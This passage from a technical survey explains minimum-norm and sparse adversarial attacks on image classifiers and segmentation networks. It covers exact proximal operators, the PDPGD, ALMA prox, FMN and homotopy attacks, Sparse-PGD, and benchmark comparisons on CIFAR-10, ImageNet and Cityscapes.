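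$$\|\delta\|-\lambda\log(-m(\delta)).$$

The logarithmic term grows to infinity as the wrong label's lead shrinks to zero, which keeps the attack on the misclassified side. In the one-pixel example the minimiser is $0.25+\lambda$, so a weight of $\lambda=0.1$ gives 0.35 and $\lambda=0.01$ gives 0.26. The attack lowers $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule and needs no search.

The barrier's gradient has length $\lambda\|\nabla m\|_2/|m|$, which is unbounded near the boundary, so any fixed step size can carry an iterate across to the side where the network classifies correctly. When that happens, the attack backtracks along the line to the previous iterate until the network misclassifies the input again.

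An earlier version, LogBarrier, used plain gradient descent and needed a smooth approximation of the ℓ∞ norm. At a typical point, the subgradient of that norm has only one non-zero entry, so a subgradient step would reduce a single pixel value. The proximal operator lowers all the largest entries together. It also lets the attacker use any measure of size with a computable proximal operator, such as total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Perturbations that are small by that measure often look like a faint tint over the whole picture.

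The ℓ∞ results were uneven. The table gives the median perturbation size in units of 1/255. On ImageNet, an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct label out of the network's top five predictions.

| Network | ProxLogBarrier | PGD | LogBarrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.73 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 9.3 | 8.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 17.0 | 0.64 | 157 |

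The paper attributes ProxLogBarrier's poor ImageNet result to the shape of the decision boundary in ℓ∞. But PGD found perturbations about 27 times smaller than ProxLogBarrier's on the same network, so ProxLogBarrier missed closer parts of the boundary. In ℓ2, ProxLogBarrier had the smallest median perturbation of all the attacks tested on that network, so a noisy starting point can't fully explain the ℓ∞ result.

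### Correcting the weight during the attack

*PDPGD* describes the attack as a game between two players. One chooses $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\|+\lambda_2\log\big(1+e^{m(\delta)}\big),$$

and the other chooses the positive weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which sum to 1. Only the first player needs a differentiable loss. The second just checks whether the label is wrong, raises $\lambda_2$ if it isn't, and lowers $\lambda_2$ if it is. The updates act on the logarithms of the weights, so the weights stay positive.

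In the one-pixel example, the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ serves as $c$ and should fluctuate around 0.5, while the perturbation crosses 0.25 in both directions. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found. Because the two players optimise different functions, the theory guarantees only a weak kind of equilibrium, not that this perturbation is the smallest possible.

PDPGD replaces the whole search with a single run. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PDPGD with ten restarts of 500 iterations took 1,316 seconds in ℓ1, while EAD took 16,222. Its perturbations were also smaller on average, by 8% on a normally trained network and by 4% on two adversarially trained ones. The restarts mattered more on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Averaged over networks and budgets, robust accuracy there was 36.05% under EAD, 38.19% under a single run of PDPGD and 35.21% under ten.

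### Shrinking and clipping in one operation

For ℓ∞, PDPGD's proximal step followed by clipping is only approximate, as explained earlier. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, derived the correct operator for their own attack, ALMA prox. The task is to find

$$p^\star=\arg\min_{p\in H}\Big\{\tfrac12\|p-v\|_2^2+\lambda\|p\|_\infty\Big\},$$

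where $v$ is the perturbation after the gradient step and $\lambda$ includes the step size.

The norm couples the entries, but only through their largest magnitude. Introduce a ceiling $\beta$ for that magnitude and minimise over both variables:

$$\min_{p,\beta}\;\tfrac12\|p-v\|_2^2+\lambda\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad-\beta\le p_i\le\beta,\quad-x_i\le p_i\le1-x_i.$$

For a fixed $\beta$, every entry has its own interval, so clipping solves the problem. Let $u=P_H(v)$ be the perturbation clipped to the pixel range. Then the solution $p_\beta$ is $u$ clipped once more, to $[-\beta,\beta]$. Only one unknown remains, and it minimises

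$$\Phi(\beta)=\tfrac12\|p_\beta-v\|_2^2+\lambda\beta.$$

$\Phi$ is convex, because minimising a jointly convex function over some of its variables leaves a convex function of the others. Away from the kinks, its slope is

$$\Phi'(\beta)=\lambda-\sum_{i:\,|u_i|>\beta}(|v_i|-\beta).$$

Minimising $\Phi$ without the pixel range gives the norm's ordinary proximal operator. Adding the pixel range removes from the sum any entry whose limit already keeps it below the ceiling.

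Let $x=(0.8,0)$, $v=(2,1)$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The first entry of $x$ can rise by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 1, so $u=(0.2,1)$. For $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1, only the second entry of $u$ exceeds $\beta$, so $1-\beta=\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$. The exact answer is $(0.2,0.5)$.

PDPGD applies the norm's proximal operator before clipping, which gives a different point. The proximal operator takes the whole 0.5 off the first entry, leaving $(1.5,1)$, and clipping then gives $(0.2,1)$. The shrinkage has no effect on the result, because clipping would have reduced the first entry to 0.2 anyway. The objective is 2.12 instead of 1.995, and the ℓ∞ norm is twice as large.

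Clipping before shrinking gives the right answer here, but not in general. With $x=(0.2,0)$ and the same $v$ and $\lambda$, the exact answer is $(0.8,0.8)$, whereas clipping first gives $(0.65,0.65)$.

To find $\beta$, one could sort the values $|u_i|$ and solve for the zero of $\Phi'$, much as in the ℓ1 projection. Rony and colleagues use a ternary search instead. The best ceiling lies between 0 and $\|u\|_\infty$. No admissible point is closer to $v$ than $u$, so a point with a larger norm than $u$ would have a higher objective. The search evaluates $\Phi$ at one third and two thirds of the interval, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats. Each round keeps two thirds of the interval. Reaching a precision of $10^{-5}$, far finer than one brightness step of 1/255, takes at most

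$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln10^{-5}}{\ln(2/3)}\right\rceil=29$$

rounds. On random vectors with 262,144 entries, the ternary search was generally faster and more accurate than three general-purpose splitting algorithms. One of them, an accelerated method, sometimes finished sooner but reached a worse objective on average.

### Using one scale for both halves of the step

Rony and colleagues also object that PDPGD's proximal step doesn't use the same scaling as its gradient step. The gradient step uses Proximal Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. They cite an earlier result that, even for convex problems, an algorithm with this kind of mismatch converges to something other than the solution.

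To see why, put the scales $s_i>0$ on the diagonal of a matrix $S$. The gradient step goes from $\delta$ to $\delta-tS^{-1}\nabla f(\delta)$. If an ordinary proximal step follows and the result is $\delta$ again, then

$$-S^{-1}\nabla f(\delta)\in\partial g(\delta),$$

where $\partial g(\delta)$ is the set of subgradients of $g$ at $\delta$. The correct condition has no $S^{-1}$.

For example, let $f(\delta)=\tfrac12(\delta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(\delta_2-1)^2$ and $g(\delta)=0.2\|\delta\|_1$. The minimiser is $(0.8,0.8)$. With fixed scales $s=(2,0.5)$ and a small enough $t$, the mismatched iteration settles at $(0.6,0.9)$. No change of penalty weight could produce that point, because the problem is symmetric in the two entries. The mismatches in EAD and ProxLogBarrier are milder because each uses one factor for all entries, which only rescales the penalty weight.

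The remedy is to measure distance in the proximal step with the same scales:

$$\operatorname{prox}^S_{tg}(v)=\arg\min_p\Big\{g(p)+\frac1{2t}\sum_is_i(p_i-v_i)^2\Big\}.$$

In the optimality condition, $S$ now multiplies the whole displacement $v-p$, which cancels the $S^{-1}$ from the gradient step and leaves $-\nabla f(\delta)\in\partial g(\delta)$ for any positive scales. In the example, each step now shrinks the first entry by $0.1t$ and the second by $0.4t$, and the iteration converges to $(0.8,0.8)$.

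The ternary search needs almost no change under a diagonal metric, although changing the metric usually makes a proximal operator harder to compute. For a fixed ceiling $\beta$, clipping still solves the problem, and only the scalar function changes, to $\tfrac12\sum_is_i(p_{\beta,i}-v_i)^2+\lambda\beta$. ALMA prox takes the diagonal entries $s_i$ from a running average of squared gradients, so its gradient step is the same as Adam's without momentum.

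### A constraint for every pixel

Rony and colleagues designed ALMA prox to attack segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. A Cityscapes street photograph has 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so fooling the network on all of them means satisfying about two million constraints. Binary search can find a single weight but not a separate one for each constraint.

An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts a separate weight, called a multiplier, for each constraint. In the first section's one-entry example, a quadratic penalty with $\rho=100$ let the solution exceed its limit by $a/\rho=0.02$, because the penalty pushes back only once the limit is exceeded. If a multiplier $\mu$ supplies part of the push, the excess is $(a-\mu)/\rho$. The method first solves the problem with $\mu=0$, which gives an excess of 0.02, and then adds $\rho\times0.02=2$ to $\mu$. Now $\mu$ equals $a$, so the next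 solution has no excess, even though $\rho$ hasn't changed.

For pixel $i$, let $d_i$ be the correct label's lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that a negative value means success. ALMA prox minimises

$$\|\delta\|_\infty+\iota_H(\delta)+\sum_iP(w\,d_i,\rho_i,\mu_i),$$

$$P(y,\rho,\mu)=\begin{cases}\mu y+\mu\rho y^2+\tfrac16\rho^2y^3&\text{if }y\ge0,\\[2pt]\dfrac{\mu y}{1-\max(1,\rho)\,y}&\text{if }y<0.\end{cases}$$

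At $y=0$ both branches have slope $\mu$. The slope rises where the pixel still has its correct label and falls where it doesn't. In the general method, this slope becomes the next multiplier. With $\mu=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the slope is 1.02 at $y=1$ and 0.25 at $y=-1$, so pixels that are already misclassified quickly lose their influence on the attack.

Some pixels may never be misclassified, and their multipliers would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. Rony and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified. The attack ignores the pixels that are hardest to misclassify, and the share it ignores rises gradually from none at the start to 1% at the end. The common factor $w$ rises by about 2% after an iteration that falls short of the 99% target and drops by about 2% otherwise, staying between 0.1 and 1.

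### Results on street scenes

Every minimum-norm attack had up to 500 iterations per image. The table gives the median ℓ∞ size of the perturbation on Cityscapes in units of 1/255, where 255 means the attack failed on at least half the images. In the targeted version, the attack had to produce the same plausible street layout for every image. DAG is an older segmentation attack that keeps adding normalised gradients until enough pixels are wrong. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so its radius came from a binary search. The table shows the best of four PGD variants in each column.

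| Attack | DeepLabV3+, untargeted | DeepLabV3+, targeted | Adversarially trained, untargeted | Adversarially trained, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 3.64 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 14.51 | 43.61 | 255 |
| FMN | 1.97 | 255 | 37.54 | 255 |
| DAG, larger step | 6.30 | 11.34 | 16.99 | 31.60 |
| PGD | 17.75 | 3.49 | – | – |

DeepLabV3+ is a standard segmentation network, here with a ResNet-50 backbone. ALMA prox fooled it on every image with a perturbation below 0.55/255. FMN, a projection-based attack, had a fairly low median perturbation in the untargeted test but failed on about 35% of the images, which raised its mean to 96.57/255. All three attacks took between 155 and 162 seconds per image, so the ternary search added little time.

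The adversarially trained network is a DeepLabV3 model by Xu and colleagues. It appears about 40 times as robust as the ordinary network when measured with PDPGD, but only about three times as robust when measured with ALMA prox. Even the smaller factor doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two networks also differ in architecture and used images of different sizes.

It is hard to say how much of ALMA prox's advantage comes from its proximal step, because it also has separate multipliers, adaptive masking, a different loss and different step sizes. In an ablation, Rony and colleagues found that masking the pixels that are hardest to attack had little effect on ALMA prox and made PDPGD slightly worse, so masking alone doesn't explain the gap. They did not run ALMA prox with the inexact operator or with a mismatched metric, which would have isolated the effects of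 those two corrections.

The smallest perturbations also exist only in floating-point arithmetic. A change of 0.24/255 is less than half a brightness step, so saving the attacked picture as an 8-bit file would round it back to the original. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor the others they tested produce valid 8-bit images. The result is useful for studying the network's decision boundary, but an attacker who has to supply an image file would need a larger perturbation.

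### Adjusting a radius instead of a weight

Another family of attacks keeps the projection and changes the size of the ball. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack from 2019, takes a gradient step on the loss and projects onto a ball of the current radius. The radius shrinks by a small fixed percentage if the result fools the network and grows by the same percentage if it doesn't. The radius soon oscillates around the distance to the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

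There is no longer a trade-off between loss and norm, so the scale of the loss matters less. If a defender multiplies all the scores by ten, the right penalty weight in the one-pixel example drops from 0.5 to 0.05. But a radius rule that depends only on whether the label is wrong behaves as before, and so does a gradient step of fixed length.

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from 2021, extends the idea to all four measures of size. After a success, it shrinks the radius below the size of the best perturbation so far. FMN-style attacks can also estimate how far away the boundary is. To first order, a perturbation of norm $r$ can reduce the correct label's lead by at most $r\|\nabla m\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The boundary should therefore be near

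$$r=\frac{m(\delta)}{\|\nabla m(\delta)\|_*}$$

from the current point. For the one-pixel example this gives $1/4$, the exact answer, because $m$ is linear there.

DDN finds fairly small perturbations quickly. In the tests in *PDPGD*, it took 165 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1,157 for the ℓ2 version of the primal-dual attack with ten restarts, and its perturbations were 3% to 8% larger on average. But on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, its average perturbation was 1.71, compared with 1.11 for the primal-dual attack. A single radius also can't help with the two million constraints of segmentation. In the Cityscapes test, FMN's loss was an average over all pixels, so it couldn't give more weight to those that were harder to attack.

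In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack called APGD-min. It sets its first radius using the dual-norm estimate, then moves the radius towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. These adjustments shrink over the run, and the step size scales with the radius. The rest is much the same as in APGD, including Croce and Hein's exact projection for ℓ1.

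### Dividing a computing budget among attacks

Scionis and colleagues built APGD-min as part of a study of how best to combine minimum-norm attacks when computation is limited. Their pool contains seven solvers, including DDN, FMN, PDPGD and its purely gradient-based variant PDGD, and ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack that preceded ALMA prox. Attacks can restart from random points or aim at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. For each image, the ensemble keeps the smallest perturbation that any of its members found.

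They score an ensemble by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let $A$ be that area, $A^\star$ the area when every attack in the pool runs at full length, and $A_0$ the area if no attack ever worked, all measured up to the budget at which the full pool has broken every image. The score is

$$\frac{A_0-A}{A_0-A^\star},$$

which equals 1 if the ensemble matches the full pool at every budget. A greedy procedure then assigns the computation. Starting from nothing, it repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra query. It learned the allocation on 17 defences from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and kept another 13 for testing.

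The number of queries allocated per image shows which approach achieves more for the queries it uses. The allocations below are grouped into those for attacks that weigh the norm against the loss (PDPGD, PDGD and ALMA) and those for attacks that adjust a radius (FMN and APGD-min).

| Norm | Total queries | Norm against loss | Adjustable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 |
| ℓ1 | 12,000 | 2,700 | 9,300 |
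| ℓ2 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| ℓ2 | 12,000 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| ℓ∞ | 12,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, where the proximal operator matters most in PDPGD, the procedure mostly selected projection-based attacks. PDPGD entered the ℓ∞ ensemble only at the highest tier. But the pool did not include ALMA prox, so the study doesn't test whether the exact operator and the matched metric would have changed this. DDN received no queries in any of the ensembles, presumably because stronger ℓ2 attacks made it redundant.

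Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test defences in ℓ2, 10 in ℓ∞ and all 13 in ℓ1. This comparison slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker.

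At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the comparison involves no interpolation and the results are closer. The ensembles left robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack did, or lower, on all 13 defences in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ1, with average advantages of 1.5 and 0.6 points. In ℓ∞ they did so on only five, and AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries in ℓ∞, at most 6,691 per image for a single budget. It therefore remains the better choice for one standard ℓ∞ budget, while the ensemble gives the whole curve in one evaluation.

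More queries can only reduce the measured distances, so an evaluator can sometimes reject a new defence early. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because further queries cannot raise the new curve. The comparison holds only for these ensembles, since a stronger attack could still lower the established defence's curve. The attacks in the pool also all rely on gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could look better than it is.

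Scionis and colleagues also rank the defences without choosing a budget. They divide the area under each defence's curve by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches, on each image, whichever real defence does best on that image. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ with a score of 87.7%, but fourteenth in ℓ1 with 25.5%.

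## Sparse attacks and non-convex constraint sets

A sparse attack limits how many entries of the image change. In one version, the attacker can change those entries by any amount the pixel range allows. The altered pixels can then differ sharply from their surroundings, so a second version also caps the size of each change. Both versions limit the ℓ0 count, which is the number of changed entries. This makes the constraint set non-convex, so much of the theory from the earlier sections does not apply.

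### Keeping the k largest entries

Let $S_k=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_0\le k\}$ be the set of perturbations with at most $k$ non-zero entries. To find the projection of $v$ onto $S_k$, suppose first that only the entries in a fixed set $T$ of size $k$ may be non-zero. The nearest such perturbation equals $v_i$ for $i\in T$ and zero elsewhere, so its squared distance from $v$ is $\sum_{i\notin T}v_i^2$. This sum is smallest when $T$ contains the $k$ entries of $v$ with the largest magnitudes. The projection therefore keeps those entries and sets the rest to zero, which is called hard thresholding.

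The projection onto the set of vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries need not be unique. For $v=(1,1)$ and $k=1$, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally close to $v$. Near such a tie, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the projection. The inputs $(1.01,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$ are 0.014 apart, but their projections, $(1.01,0)$ and $(0,1.01)$, are 1.43 apart. Projection onto a convex set cannot do this, because it never increases the distance between two points.

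The pixel range can change which entries to keep. Let $u=P_H(v)$ be $v$ clipped to the pixel range. Keeping entry $i$ lowers its squared error from $v_i^2$ to $(v_i-u_i)^2$, so the exact projection keeps the $k$ entries with the largest values of

$$v_i^2-(v_i-u_i)^2.$$

Suppose that $v=(2,0.8)$, that the first entry can rise by only 0.1, and that $k=1$. Keeping the first entry reduces the squared distance to $v$ by 0.39, and keeping the second reduces it by 0.64, so the exact projection keeps the second. Code that selects by magnitude and then clips would keep the first.

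On $S_k$, a point that a projected gradient step leaves in place for one step size may move for another, which cannot happen on a convex set. For example, let $k=1$ and suppose the attack minimises $f(\delta)=\tfrac12(\delta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(\delta_2-2)^2$. The best point in $S_1$ is $(0,2)$, where $f=0.5$. From $(1,0)$, where $f=2$, a gradient step of size $t$ leads to $(1,2t)$. If $t<0.5$, the projection sets the second entry to zero and returns to $(1,0)$, so the attack is stuck. If $t$ is slightly larger than 0.5, the projection keeps the second entry and the attack converges to $(0,2)$.

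Ignoring the pixel range, a perturbation with $k$ non-zero entries is a fixed point when the derivative is zero at those entries and, at every other entry $i$, $t|\partial f/\partial\delta_i|$ does not exceed the smallest non-zero magnitude in the perturbation. A smaller step size $t$ therefore creates more fixed points. PGD₀, the ℓ0 version of PGD that Croce and Hein published in 2019, takes a gradient step and then projects in this way. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ very often gets trapped in local maxima of the loss.

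### Convergence without convexity

One guarantee survives. Let $F=f+g$, where $f$ has a gradient that changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and $g$ may be non-convex. The proximal gradient step $\delta^+$ still minimises

$$g(p)+\langle\nabla f(\delta),p-\delta\rangle+\frac1{2t}\|p-\delta\|_2^2$$

over $p$. Its value at $\delta^+$ is therefore no larger than $g(\delta)$, its value at $p=\delta$. Combining this with the upper bound on $f$ from the descent proof gives

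$$F(\delta^+)\le F(\delta)-\frac12\Big(\frac1t-\beta\Big)\|\delta^+-\delta\|_2^2.$$

The argument does not require $g$ to be convex, but the step size $t$ must be below $1/\beta$ instead of $2/\beta$. The smoothness assumption must also hold on the segment between the two perturbations, part of which can lie outside $S_k$.

If $F$ is bounded below, the inequality forces the steps to shrink to zero. Shrinking steps could still add up to an infinite distance, so proofs of convergence usually assume the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) property as well. Near a critical point with value $F^\star$, it requires an increasing concave function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=0$ such that

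$$\varphi'\big(F(\delta)-F^\star\big)\,\operatorname{dist}\big(0,\partial F(\delta)\big)\ge1$$

wherever $F(\delta)$ is slightly above $F^\star$. Here $\partial F$ is the set of generalised subgradients. The property rules out objectives so flat that the iterates could wander forever.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) state a convergence theorem in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. The whole sequence of iterates converges to a critical point if the objective has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) property, the iterates have a finite limit point, each step lowers the objective sufficiently, and the subgradients are small relative to the steps.

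A critical point is a point where zero is a generalised subgradient, which is a very weak condition for an ℓ0 penalty. The count of nonzero entries jumps by 1 as soon as an entry leaves zero, so a line of any slope through zero stays below it nearby. A zero entry therefore satisfies the condition whatever its partial derivative. This means $\delta=0$ is always a critical point, so the theorem alone can't rule out that the attack returns the clean image.

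### The ℓ0 count with an interval constraint

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, combine an ℓ0 penalty with a cap on each change:

$$\min_\delta\;f(\delta)+\lambda\|\delta\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The cap and the pixel range together confine entry $i$ to an interval $[l_i,u_i]$ that contains zero. Since the count is a sum over entries, so is the whole proximal problem, and each entry has two candidate answers:

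- Setting $p_i=0$ costs $v_i^2/(2t)$.
- Any non-zero value costs $\lambda+(p_i-v_i)^2/(2t)$. The best choice is $c_i$, the nearest number to $v_i$ in the interval, at a cost of $\lambda+(c_i-v_i)^2/(2t)$.

Comparing the two costs gives the exact operator:

$$p_i=\begin{cases}c_i&\text{if }v_i^2-(v_i-c_i)^2>2t\lambda,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At equality, both answers are optimal. If the interval does not bind, then $c_i=v_i$ and the test reduces to $|v_i|>\sqrt{2t\lambda}$, which is hard thresholding with a fixed threshold.

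With $v_i=2$, the interval $[-0.1,0.1]$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=1$, hard thresholding keeps the entry because 2 exceeds $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and clipping then gives 0.1. The proximal objective is $1+1.9^2/2=2.805$ at 0.1 but only 2 at zero, so the exact operator returns zero. With this interval, $v_i$ would have to exceed 10.05 for the exact operator to return a nonzero value. *PDPGD* thresholds and then clips, so its ℓ0 step is only approximate. The rule that allowed clipping after the proximal step for ℓ1 assumed that each term was convex, but the ℓ0 terms are not convex because they jump at zero.

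The exact test has a simple interpretation. For an entry that is currently zero, $v_i=-t\,\partial f/\partial\delta_i$. If the proposed change exceeds the cap $\varepsilon$ and the pixel range leaves enough room, the operator changes the entry when

$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\delta_i}\right|>\lambda+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2t}.$$

The left side is the reduction in $f$ that the linear approximation predicts for a full change of $\varepsilon$. The right side is the penalty for changing one more entry plus the proximal penalty for moving that far. Thresholding before clipping compares $|\partial f/\partial\delta_i|$ with $\sqrt{2\lambda/t}$, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so it can incur the full penalty for changing an entry even when the cap leaves almost no reduction in $f$.

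### The homotopy attack

Zhu and colleagues use this operator in nmAPG, an accelerated proximal gradient method that Li and Lin published in 2015 for non-convex problems. The method extrapolates from the previous two iterates, much as FISTA does in EAD, and takes a proximal step from the resulting point. If that step does not lower the objective enough, nmAPG falls back on an ordinary proximal gradient step. It chooses the step size by line search because $\beta$ is unknown.

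The attack chooses the weight $\lambda$ with a homotopy method, which solves a sequence of problems with decreasing $\lambda$, starting each one from the previous solution. To find the initial $\lambda$, the attack raises it until one iteration from the clean image leaves the image unchanged, then lowers it until one iteration changes the image, and multiplies the result by a constant. It then repeatedly runs nmAPG, checks the label, and reduces $\lambda$ until the network makes the desired error.

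On a neural network this alone works poorly, because a tiny reduction in $\lambda$ can suddenly add many entries. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit how many non-zero entries each round of the homotopy may add. After every inner iteration, the attack keeps only the largest entries up to this limit. If the average change per altered entry falls well below $\varepsilon$, the existing entries are not fully used, and Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of a poor local minimum. The attack then temporarily lowers the limit on new entries and runs gradient descent on the existing ones.

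The table gives the average number of changed colour values in tests with a cap of 0.05. The CIFAR-10 tests used a small convolutional network with 80% accuracy, and the ImageNet tests used Inception-v3. For the targeted attacks, the averages cover nine target labels per image. GreedyFool adds entries with large gradients and later removes unnecessary ones. SAPF treats the choice of entries as an integer programme. StrAttack is the group-sparse method from *Structured Adversarial Attack*.

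| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 289 | 116 | 10,837 | 1,128 |
| SAPF | 518 | 352 | 54,743 | 2,063 |
| StrAttack | 546 | – | 55,410 | – |
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 72 | 2,706 | 387 |

Every attack succeeded on every image. The targeted homotopy attack changed 5.4% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 1% in an ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, it moved each changed value by 0.048 on average, almost the full cap of 0.05, compared with 0.035 for GreedyFool and 0.015 for StrAttack. SAPF and StrAttack have no cap, so Zhu and colleagues tuned them until their average ℓ∞ size was close to 0.05. The comparison with GreedyFool is the cleanest because it enforces the same cap as the homotopy attack.

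GreedyFool is much faster than the homotopy attack, though. It took 0.43 seconds per targeted CIFAR-10 attack, against 22.6 for the homotopy attack. On ImageNet the times were 71 and 517 seconds. The homotopy attack was still at least three times as fast as SAPF and StrAttack, which rerun their whole optimisation for many penalty weights.

In an ablation, the full homotopy attack changed 168 entries on CIFAR-10 and 2,889 on ImageNet. Without the added controls, it changed 223 and 16,343, and nmAPG with a binary search for $\lambda$ changed 283 and 13,582. On ImageNet, both stripped-down versions changed more entries than GreedyFool did in the main test. The convergence theorem covers only nmAPG, which does not include truncating the perturbation after each iteration. Zhu and colleagues also did not compare their exact operator with thresholding followed by clipping, so the operator's contribution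 is unmeasured.

### Groups of pixels

A colour pixel has three entries. A viewer sees one altered pixel whether the attack changes one of them or all three, so many attacks count pixels instead of entries. More generally, one can divide the image into groups $G$ and pay $\lambda$ for each group that contains a non-zero entry. Within an active group, each entry takes its clipped value $c_i$. By the same comparison of costs, the exact operator keeps a group when

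$$\|v_G\|_2^2-\|v_G-c_G\|_2^2>2t\lambda,$$

and sets the whole group to zero otherwise. Without the interval, the test becomes $\|v_G\|_2>\sqrt{2t\lambda}$.

*PDPGD* compares the largest entry in the group with this threshold. For a pixel with $v_G=(1,1,1)$ and $t=\lambda=1$, the largest entry is below the threshold of 1.41, so PDPGD removes the pixel, giving an objective value of $3/2$. The exact operator keeps the pixel because its ℓ2 norm of 1.73 exceeds the threshold, giving a lower objective value of 1. If we ignore the interval, PDPGD's test never keeps a group that it should remove, but it wrongly removes some groups whose change is spread over several channels, with norms up to $\sqrt3$ times the threshold.

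The homotopy attack needs only this change of operator to produce group-sparse perturbations. On CIFAR-10 it changed 5.5 of 80 groups on average, and on ImageNet 8.7 of 423, again with 100% success. Concentrating the changes in groups made them less sparse overall. The attack altered 502 entries on CIFAR-10 and 7,711 on ImageNet, about three times as many as when it penalized each entry separately.

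### Separating positions from magnitudes

Sparse-PGD is a fixed-budget attack that changes at most $k$ pixels by any allowed amount. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as $\delta=p\odot m$, where $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones with at most $k$ ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The changes in $p$ only have to keep pixel values in range, so the attack updates them with sign steps and clipping, as in ℓ∞ PGD.

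A gradient step can't change a binary mask directly, so the attack keeps a real-valued score for each pixel and moves the scores along the normalised gradient. It then applies a sigmoid function to map the scores to values between 0 and 1, and sets the mask to 1 at the $k$ pixels with the highest values. Because the sigmoid is increasing, it doesn't affect which pixels are selected for given scores, only the size of the score gradients. The attack skips the top-$k$ selection when computing those gradients because the selection has no useful derivative.

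This design removes the trap in the two-entry example. With PGD₀, an entry outside the current selection returns to zero after every step, so it must overtake a selected entry in a single step. In Sparse-PGD, an unselected pixel keeps its magnitude, and its score can rise over many iterations until it enters the mask. The mask can still get stuck, because small changes in the scores leave their order unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three iterations while the attack is failing, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

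There are two versions of the gradient for $p$. One updates $p$ only at the pixels in the mask, which refines the values for the current selection. The other multiplies the loss gradient by the sigmoid values instead of the mask. These values are positive and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it updates $p$ by the same step size inside and outside the mask. Pixels outside the mask therefore already have updated values if the attack selects them later. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's scores, for up to 10,000 iterations each.

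The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column shows the stronger of its two versions for each network. SAIF also splits the perturbation into a mask and magnitudes, but it updates both with the Frank–Wolfe method.

| Training of the network | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
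| Clean images | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ (PORT) | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ2 (PORT) | 17.2 | 48.0 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1 (ℓ1-APGD) | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| ℓ0 (TRADES with PGD₀) | 61.1 | 67.9 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| ℓ0 (TRADES with Sparse-PGD) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Sparse-PGD beats PGD₀ and SAIF on every network, often by a wide margin. But on networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ0 attacks, the gradient-free search is stronger than Sparse-PGD. It lowers the robust accuracy of the network trained with Sparse-PGD to about 62%, compared with 81.7% when only gradient-based attacks are used.

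Zhong and Liu attribute this gradient masking to the non-convex constraint, since projection can push an update far from the gradient's direction. Training must also affect how informative the gradients are, because the constraint is the same for every network in the table, yet Sparse-PGD is stronger than the random search on those trained for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

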